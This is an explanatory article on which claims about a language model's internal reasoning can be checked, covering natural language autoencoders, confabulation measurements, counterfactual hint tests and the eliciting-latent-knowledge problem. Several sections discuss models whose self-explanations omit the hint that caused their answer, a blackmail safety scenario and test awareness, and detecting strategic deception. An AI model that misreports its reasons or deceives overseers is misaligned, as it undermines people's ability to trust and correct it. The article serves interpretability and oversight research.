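# Which Statements About an AI Model's Internal Reasoning Can Be Checked Against Ground Truth

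## What does it mean to check a claim about a model's reasoning?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Its developers design a training process that adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the output is good enough, rather than writing its abilities by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. People still make many claims about what happens inside a model, such as that it planned its rhyme in advance, relied on a hint, suspected it was being tested, or lied. Researchers can compare some of these claims with an independent fact, but they have no such fact for others, and in some cases none may exist.

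### What the network computes, and who describes it

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers. Every layer recomputes the list using the lists for earlier tokens, so by the middle layers the list for "bank" differs between a passage about rivers and one about loans. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. The network uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

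Descriptions of this process come from three sources. Interpretability tools read or alter the activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation, such as the language of the text. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few active features, which people or other models then label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a few paragraphs of prose.

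The second source is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer or action. Like the answer, it is output, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that reading it makes no direct use of the network's internals, although people often treat it as a window into them.

The third source is the self-report, a model's answer to a question about its own states, reasons or dispositions. When a user asks a model why it chose an answer, the network runs again with that answer as part of its input. Eftekharizadeh (2026) stresses in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees any connection between this second computation and whatever produced the original answer. The model could be constructing a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

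### Ground truth, corroboration and plausibility

Ground truth is a fact that settles whether a claim is true and is established independently of the tool or report being tested. People often use two other things in its place.

Agreement between two methods, or corroboration, is evidence for a claim but does not settle it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, received an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported the same conclusion. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the two methods would go wrong for different reasons. But in the same work,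 the autoencoder's descriptions agreed well with the features of sparse autoencoders and still contained false statements about the input at a substantial rate. Features tend to capture broad concepts, so comparing descriptions with them can miss a wrong name or an invented quotation.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six ways in which a broken measurement returned a believable number instead of an error. Two methods may therefore agree even though both are wrong, either by accident or because they share a fault. Disagreement is more informative, because if two methods describe the same component in incompatible ways, at least one description is wrong.

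The other stand-in is plausibility. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output, and it can be one without the other. The standard source for this distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached that prediction. This may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on the explanation.

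They therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility. Anyone who could tell by reading whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it matches the model either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the better-looking explanations and will make better decisions, even though the highlighting doesn't show which words mattered to the model. Sharkey and colleagues report a similar problem in practice, where a common labelling method, looking at the inputs that activate a component most strongly, often yields plausible labels for arbitrarily chosen directions.

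Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so on some inputs it will not match what the model does. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. This is sensible, but it does not settle what faithfulness should be measured against. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. It reports that researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results vary across tasks and models.

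A description can also be true but unfaithful. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) requires a model's testimony about itself to be both accurate and causal, meaning that the model makes the claim because the claim is true. A model that had only learned from its training text that models like it tend to be cautious might correctly describe itself as cautious without consulting anything about itself.

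### The three anchors

An anchor is the kind of independent fact with which one can compare a claim. There are three.

*Input content* is the text that the model received. It sits in a log, and anyone with the log can search it.

*Counterfactual behaviour* is what the model does when somebody changes one thing, runs it again many times and measures the difference.

A *planted fact* is a behaviour, piece of knowledge, objective or internal state that researchers put into a model and therefore know about. In very small networks, they can plant the whole mechanism by compiling a simple program into the weights.

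A claim is anchored if it can be checked against at least one of these facts, and unanchored otherwise. The label applies to each claim rather than to the tool that produced it, and a single paragraph of a tool's output may contain both kinds.

### Six claims about one transcript

In a hypothetical transcript, a user pastes in a passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty and asks a multiple-choice question about it. A hint above the question states that an expert chose option B, but B is wrong. The model writes a few lines of reasoning that do not mention the expert, then answers B. Someone then makes six claims.

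| Claim | What would settle it | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| The text concerns Korean history | Reading the text | Input content |
| The text names King Jungjong | Searching the text for the name | Input content |
| Without the hint, the answer would change | Many runs with and without the hint | Counterfactual behaviour |
| Its developers trained the model to hide a secret | The record of its training | Planted fact |
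| The model thinks this is a test | No agreed fact | None |
| The model meant to deceive the user | No agreed fact | None |

The two claims about the text are the easiest to check, and they resemble real output. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on a passage about Korean historical records, the descriptions got the broad theme right, but one also cited a particular source that the passage did not mention. Searching the passage is enough to find this error, but a search can only check claims about the text. If the king's name is absent, the claim that the text names him is false, though the network may still have been computing something that involved him.

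The claim about the hint has a direct test. Eftekharizadeh put almost exactly this sentence about an expert in front of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option, and ran each question with and without it. The measure was

flip rate = P(model answers X | hint names X) − P(model answers X | no hint).

The second term is necessary because models tend to prefer early options and would sometimes have picked X without the hint. Here they did so about 22 percent of the time. The hint raised the rate by 68.3, 63.8 and 65.0 percentage points in three small open models. Yet when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models in the study attributed the answer to the hint, its largest known influence, in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

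Those figures are averages over many questions. To settle the claim about one transcript, a researcher has to rerun that transcript more than once, because the program normally picks each token with some randomness. Even with that randomness turned off, so that the program always picks the most probable token, commercial services can return different outputs, a problem that Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sets out to explain.

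The developers who trained a model can say whether they trained it to hide a secret, though an outside auditor may have to ask them. Training records can also settle claims about what a model learned without anyone intending it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the autoencoder's output suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English and left the reply in the original language.

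The record proves that the training took place, but not what effect it had. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make this point in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* about training a model on documents that describe an invented fact. The model only sometimes comes to behave as if it believed the fact, and finding out whether it does takes the same methods as for any other belief.

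The fifth claim, that the model thinks the transcript is a test, is easy to confuse with whether the transcript is a test, which whoever wrote it knows. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a simulated office in which the model has an opportunity for blackmail, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about being tested, while the autoencoder's text described a scenario constructed to manipulate the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot check this against ground truth because "the model's true belief is unobservable". They could only check whether their measure rose and fell when it should, for instance when they made the scenario more realistic.

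The sixth claim requires still more evidence. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. In the imagined transcript, one can verify that the answer is wrong, that the hint caused it and that the written reasoning leaves the hint out. These facts don't establish that the model attempted to deceive anyone, because that also depends on what the model believed and wanted.

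### Three ways to lack an anchor

Sometimes a claim lacks ground truth only because nobody has run the test that would supply it. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, give an example in which a model rejects a job applicant. Asked for the smallest edit to the résumé that would reverse the decision, the model changes a biology degree to one in computer science. Until someone submits the edited résumé, the only evidence that the degree matters is the model's own statement. The test must be run in a new conversation, because the earlier request may otherwise lead the model to say yes. In the example, the answer did change, which confirms the model's prediction. It does not prove that the degree was the reason for the first rejection, because other edits might also have reversed the decision.

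Many possible checks have not been run. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. About 44 percent said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5 percent either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Checking claims of this sort requires only work, money or access to the model.

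In other cases every physical fact is available, but people have no agreed rule for deciding from those facts whether the claim is true. This is unusual, as a comparison with brains shows. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, pooled recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories and obtained 621,733 units, of which 75,708 passed their tests as well-isolated single neurons. Each animal contributed only a fraction of these. Researchers who have an artificial network's weights rarely lack data. They can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, as the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes. They can also restore the same state, change a single number and run the network again.

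Having complete data about a system is not enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors in a simulated chip while it ran three early video games, and applied standard neuroscience methods. When they removed transistors one by one, they found some whose loss stopped only one game. Those transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording could recognise this mistake because engineers had designed the chip and knew how it worked, but nobody has an equivalent account of how a trained language model works.

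Claims about a model's beliefs are harder to check, because it is unclear what a complete record of the model would have to show for them to be true. The philosopher David Lewis asked how to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a person he called Karl from all the physical facts about him. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem for machines, starting from the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, which are largely available for a language model. But some philosophers count a system as believing something if attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour, while others require an internal structure that represents the thing believed. The two groups could read the same complete record and disagree about whether the model thinks it is being tested.

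The remaining possibility is that no observation would distinguish the claim from its rivals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that cannot be told apart using the available interactions with a model. Evidence may identify the class without establishing which hypothesis in it is true. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. We could attribute to this person the belief that it is on the bed, in the cupboard or in a coat pocket. Many such attributions predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which is correct.

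Putting a claim in this group calls for caution, because whether two cases can be distinguished depends on the instruments. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The silence about the expert in the imagined transcript is similarly ambiguous. The computation that produced the explanation may never have used the hint, or it may have used the hint without the explanation mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh shows that we cannot tell which happened from any number of transcripts, but we might from an experiment on the activations.

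The claim that the model meant to deceive is harder to check. A model that wanted to mislead the user and a model that had learned to leave such hints out of its explanations could write the same words here. Testing in different situations might distinguish them, since only the model that wanted to mislead should adjust when its audience becomes suspicious. Even then, there is no agreed rule for how much adjustment counts as an intention.

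## Can we check a claim about what the model has read?

Since May 2026, several groups have compared the output of natural language autoencoders with the text the model received and found many false claims. A harder problem is that the other claims in the same paragraph could be false even if every claim about the text were true.

### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder compresses something and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. In this method, the compressed version is English prose, and three copies of one language model are used. The first, the target, is the model under study, and its weights stay fixed. The second, the verbalizer, receives a single activation from the target and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages. The third, the reconstructor, receives only that description and produces a list of numbers that should match the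 original activation as closely as possible.

An activation is not a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put it into the verbalizer's prompt at the point where the numbers for a word would normally go. They cut the reconstructor off at the layer from which the activation came and add a final step that converts its last activation into an estimate. Training reduces the reconstruction loss,

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

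where h is the activation, z is the description that the verbalizer wrote for it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that guessed the average every time would score 0, and one that rebuilt every activation exactly would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

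The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that give lower reconstruction error. A further penalty keeps the writing close to the verbalizer's initial style, because nothing else in the loss requires readable English.

The verbalizer gets its starting style from a warm start. A plain copy of the target model has never processed an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut passages of text off at random points and prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use at each point to predict what came next. One passage, on a purge at the Korean court in 1519, broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the dynasty's name needed completing and that the passage was a formal historical chronicle. The team then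 trained the verbalizer to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from summaries. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude wrote these summaries from the text alone, without seeing any activations, so the verbalizer began by imitating what a well-informed reader would guess about the model from the passage.

### Why a false claim can go unpunished

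The description affects the reward only through AR(z), the reconstructor's estimate. Two descriptions that produce the same estimate get the same reward, even if one is true and the other false. The reward is also a single number for the whole description, so it doesn't score individual sentences.

Suppose the verbalizer writes that the Korean passage names King Jungjong when it doesn't. Removing his name would raise the reward only if it brought the reconstructor's estimate closer to the activation. It might instead move the estimate further away, because the name points the reconstructor towards the passage's actual subject, Korean court politics in the early sixteenth century.

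*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes this as the difference between picking out a state and saying what it does. In its hypothetical example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If we replace the claim about softening bad news with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as far as the new wording changes the reconstructor's estimate of the state.

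Chalnev, who arrived at a similar method independently, found that a description can identify an activation and still get the text wrong. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, the descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases. Yet for a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

True information can go unrewarded as well. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that when all activations have length one, the best expected loss for a description z is

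2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that z could be describing. Imagine that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The true statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions did. The best loss stays at 2, and the statement earns nothing.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise, as "horizontal" does. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA still rewards descriptions for predicting the activation rather than for being right about the text.

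### How often the descriptions are wrong

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text of the kind used in training. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from the autoencoder's descriptions, sorted them by specificity and judged each against the text. Its judgments were generally reliable but included some mistakes. About 64 percent of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28 percent of those naming a person, place or other entity and 24 percent of those giving a specific detail, such as a quotation. Most of the false claims were at least related to the topic.

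The same study looked for ways to judge a claim without the text, including whether the claim was repeated. The team ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared at earlier positions. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. Repetition is useful but limited evidence, because the same verbalizer describes neighbouring activations from the same passage and could repeat a wrong guess.

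The other sign was that removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. Removing a false claim related to the topic also did more harm than removing an unrelated false one, which fits the example of the invented king. In individual transcripts, these differences were too noisy for the reconstructor to be more than a weak check on any one claim.

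The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude autoencoders trained longer, though it might be expected to fall if true claims help reconstruction more. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the autoencoders Anthropic had released for four open models, 76 to 93 percent of claims lacked support in the text.

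That figure doesn't measure how many claims were false. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, so an accurate report of something the model had inferred would count against the autoencoder. Other claims are clearly wrong. For a sentence giving the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

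A summer 2026 experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, cited by Lek and colleagues, tested how much the warm start matters. Researchers trained one autoencoder on Claude's normal summaries and another on summaries Claude was told to make false. A judge then scored the claims against the text.

| Warm-start summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
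|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning did remove useless text. When every warm-start summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. False statements remained, presumably because they carried information. For example, the deliberately false summaries nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and those words may account for much of the reconstruction. This was a small model with a small training set, and its claims were much less accurate than those of the Claude autoencoder.

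Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in a description by replacing each with a false alternative, rather than deleting it, and measuring the drop in reconstruction quality. For a released Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoder, only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference when replaced. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Reconstruction was still far better than chance, survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended mostly on the general subject of the passage.

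An experiment on a larger model, Qwen 3.6-27B, seems to show the opposite. Swapping all the names, numbers and quotations in a description for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. Yet about 90 percent of the original details had no support in the input. The two results may differ because the models differ, and because changing every detail at once is a stronger intervention than changing one claim. Under either result, reconstruction is a poor test of truth, since the details either made little difference or helped despite being mostly false.

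Dingeto also found that false wording can become a private code. In a synthetic setting where every fact was known, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on particular false statements in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor used those statements far less but still used the true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. Those tests could miss a code made of false content, because translating a sentence that names the wrong king doesn't correct the name.

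### Does an activation reader add anything to the text?

Even an entirely accurate description could just repeat what is in the log. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all the tasks they used to track their autoencoders during training. They use these tasks to compare autoencoders and do not present them as evidence that the tool is uniquely useful.

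In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared two earlier activation readers with a baseline, the same language model given the original text and the question but no activations. One reader, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into the prompt of a model without further training. The other, LIT, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency. On Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64 percent and Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. On a second model, Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both.

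Their next test separated information in the target from information in the reader. They trained a target on biographies of invented people, with invented countries, foods and sports, and confirmed that it had learned them. Neither reader, without that training, answered any question correctly from the target's activations. They then trained the readers, but not the target, on the biographies. The readers now answered correctly between 12 and 50 percent of the time, although a faithful reader would have scored zero because the target had no information about these facts.

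These results came from small models and older methods. A natural language autoencoder differs in that its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, but because the two models begin with the same knowledge, it is harder to tell which one an answer came from.

Activation oracles raise the same difficulty. Anthropic describes training them on three kinds of question: how a model will behave given its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), yes-or-no questions about a passage, and what text came before or after a token. The trainers can supply the answers because they have the text. Anthropic's researchers give the example of a target model that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics could infer that conclusion from those facts and report it as if the target model had represented it.

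A reader can also miss information that is in the activation. Chalnev gave a model arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. On problems of medium difficulty, a probe recovered the answer's first digit every time. The reader's written descriptions mostly contained numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem.

Some newer evidence is more favourable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. They tried 32 phrasings of each question, and for almost every one the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions supplied something that the model did not report when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from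 the text alone, so a stronger reader did not need the activations. The study also checked the answers against facts about the writers, which leaves open how Qwen represented them.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, described the underlying problem before any of these tools existed. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A part of the system called the predictor works out what a camera will show if the system takes certain actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looked fine. The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the picture.

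The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People can train it on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts the information in the predictor's computation into human terms. A human simulator computes what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases a person would be right, so both reporters give identical answers and have the same loss. When the video wrongly shows the diamond in place, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people supplying the training answers ever make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

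With activation readers, the logged text plays the part of the video. One possible reader reports what the target represents. Another recovers as much of the text as it can from the activation and then reports what a sensible person would infer from it. Suppose they do equally well on every claim that graders can check against the text. The effect of a score on our confidence is then

odds after the score = odds before × P(score | reads the state) / P(score | infers from the text).

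If both readers would score 95 percent, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, even if we check ten thousand more claims of the same kind.

The text-inferring reader is a serious possibility because the warm start teaches similar behaviour and Li and colleagues showed that such a reader is feasible. They trained a separate model to recover the input from activations, then answered questions from the recovered text. When they used activations from every token, this method matched LIT on about half the tasks.

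Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate, however, that a verbalizer has less material for new inferences than a model that can reread the whole transcript, because it receives only one activation. A real verbalizer may well do both, reading some claims from the activation and guessing others.

Showing that a reader's answers change when the activation changes does not establish that they describe the activation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a related proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers respond to the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities consistent with the video, so its answers depend on the state but don't describe it.

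### What follows from a good score

If the verbalizer's claims about the details of particular passages are reliably correct, the activation must contain those details or clues to them, because the verbalizer receives no other information about the passage. We can also expect similar accuracy from the same autoencoder on similar text. However, this accuracy does not show that the target used the information.

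The score also does not carry over to claims about what the model suspects or intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results characterise confabulation "only for claims about the input text, not for claims about model cognition". Even if 64 percent of claims about themes are true, the rate for claims about suspicion could be higher or lower, and no one has a set of marked answers from which to calculate it.

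A bad score on claims about what the model has read still justifies caution about claims about its reasoning, since the same verbalizer writes both. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that the same problem could extend to claims about internal reasoning. Anthropic advises reading for themes and confirming findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where people least need it, because confirmation is hardest to find for hidden objectives and deception.

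The most informative cases are those where the text and the model's state differ. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages without being asked, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model wrote in it. This happened in all five transcripts examined, each with a different language, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. An English prompt alone would have given a reader little reason to guess Russian. The faulty training data found afterwards supports the idea that the descriptions reflected something in the model.

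A grader with only the prompt might have marked "the user is a native Russian speaker" as unsupported, which is a problem for the natural remedy of rewarding accuracy about the text. In the Qwen 3.6-27B experiment, adding a reward for names and numbers that appear in the input raised the share of names and numbers that did so from 12 to 42 percent, without reducing reconstruction quality. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 training steps, and accuracy rose substantially. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

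Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the source text would bias descriptions away from information found only in the activations. One of Bazzani and Mossing's results fits this warning. After the accuracy training, their autoencoder became worse at reporting concepts that they had injected into the activations. Those concepts were not in the text, so a reader that had learned to avoid claims that the text did not support would leave them out. Bazzani and Mossing do not offer this explanation, and the drop could have another cause, but we would expect such a drop if the reward had moved the reader towards the human simulator.

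Dingeto's remedy instead changes the target model's training, adding small classifiers that predict chosen facts about the text from the model's activations. This keeps those facts easy to read. A newly trained probe can then check the verbalizer's claims about them. On a small pretrained model, Dingeto edited false claims into descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones about 95 percent of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. The method covers only facts chosen in advance and requires control over the target's training.

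Bazzani and Mossing's improved autoencoder, which also used more layers and earlier tokens, made fewer false claims about the input and did better on most of their tests. But it was no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer.

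## Can we check a claim about what caused an answer?

A transcript shows what a model read and what it answered, but not which part of the text produced the answer. We can find this out by changing parts of the text and seeing whether the answer changes. An explanation that names a cause therefore predicts how the model would answer if the text were different, and an experiment can contradict that prediction.

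### Explanations as predictions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) judges explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, meaning how well they let someone predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it then says that penguins can't, that answer is correct, but the explanation misled the reader about the model.

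The main score, precision, is the share of related questions on which the answer a reader infers from the explanation matches the model's actual answer. A second score, generality, measures how varied those questions are. In one example, GPT-4 said that a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca because Moroccans rarely eat pork. From that explanation, a reader would expect pork belly to be hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it would not be. On a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84 percent. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations, so the gap between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg described also appears in measurements.

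Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because a reader might have guessed the same answers without it. Later studies therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation.

For a claim that some feature of the prompt caused a behaviour, the quantity to predict is a difference between two rates:

effect = P(behaviour | edited prompt) − P(behaviour | original prompt).

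The flip rate for the expert's hint was a difference of this kind. The researcher had written the hint and knew which feature to test, but in an ordinary conversation someone must first work out which features might matter.

### How CHIVE finds and tests causes

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with a four-step system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

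1. **Sample.** CHIVE runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response. This question stays fixed from then on, so nobody can adjust the definition to suit a hypothesis.
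3. **Investigate.** An agent proposes causes and runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards investigations with low scores.

Each investigation produces a written explanation and a set of measured effects. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measurements as ground truth, because a language model wrote the explanation and may have missed or misidentified some causes. They turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims in between so that fewer labels are wrong by chance.

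One investigation concerned a programming mistake by Google's Gemma-3-27B. A user had asked it to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said that it returned 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters a and b and left the rest of the code alone, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30:

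effect = 1/30 − 26/30 = −25/30, a drop of about 83 points.

With only 30 responses on each side, the true drop could differ from the measured one. Newcombe's method, a standard calculation for small samples, gives a 95 percent range of about 62 to 92 points, and even the low end supports the claim. If the observed rates are the true rates, at most 1 in 26 of the original errors would have survived the renaming, so at least 25 in 26 depended on the names.

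A label of "false" is harder to interpret. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters really did lowered the error rate from about 87 to 73 percent. That drop is under 15 points, which is small enough to label a claim false. But the same calculation gives a range from a rise of 7 points to a drop of 33, so the experiment rules out a very large effect but doesn't show whether the comment helped at all.

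### Did reading the activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A language model, the predictor, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to one of the tools.

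The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
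| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Making more tool calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to optimise each tool's prompts and settings.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. The predictor needed the connection between them. Among 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, a judge found an explicit causal statement in the autoencoder's output for only three, or 0.6 percent. Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of these claims, but also for 30 percent of the claims whose edit had no effect. Adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction raised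 its score by 0.001.

A description can even point to the wrong cause. In an earlier run, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared once in the prompt, as the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor's explanation was that Gemma had thought of a celebrity, and its probability for the true claim fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Gemma may well have represented xqc as a famous streamer, but it got the name from the default.

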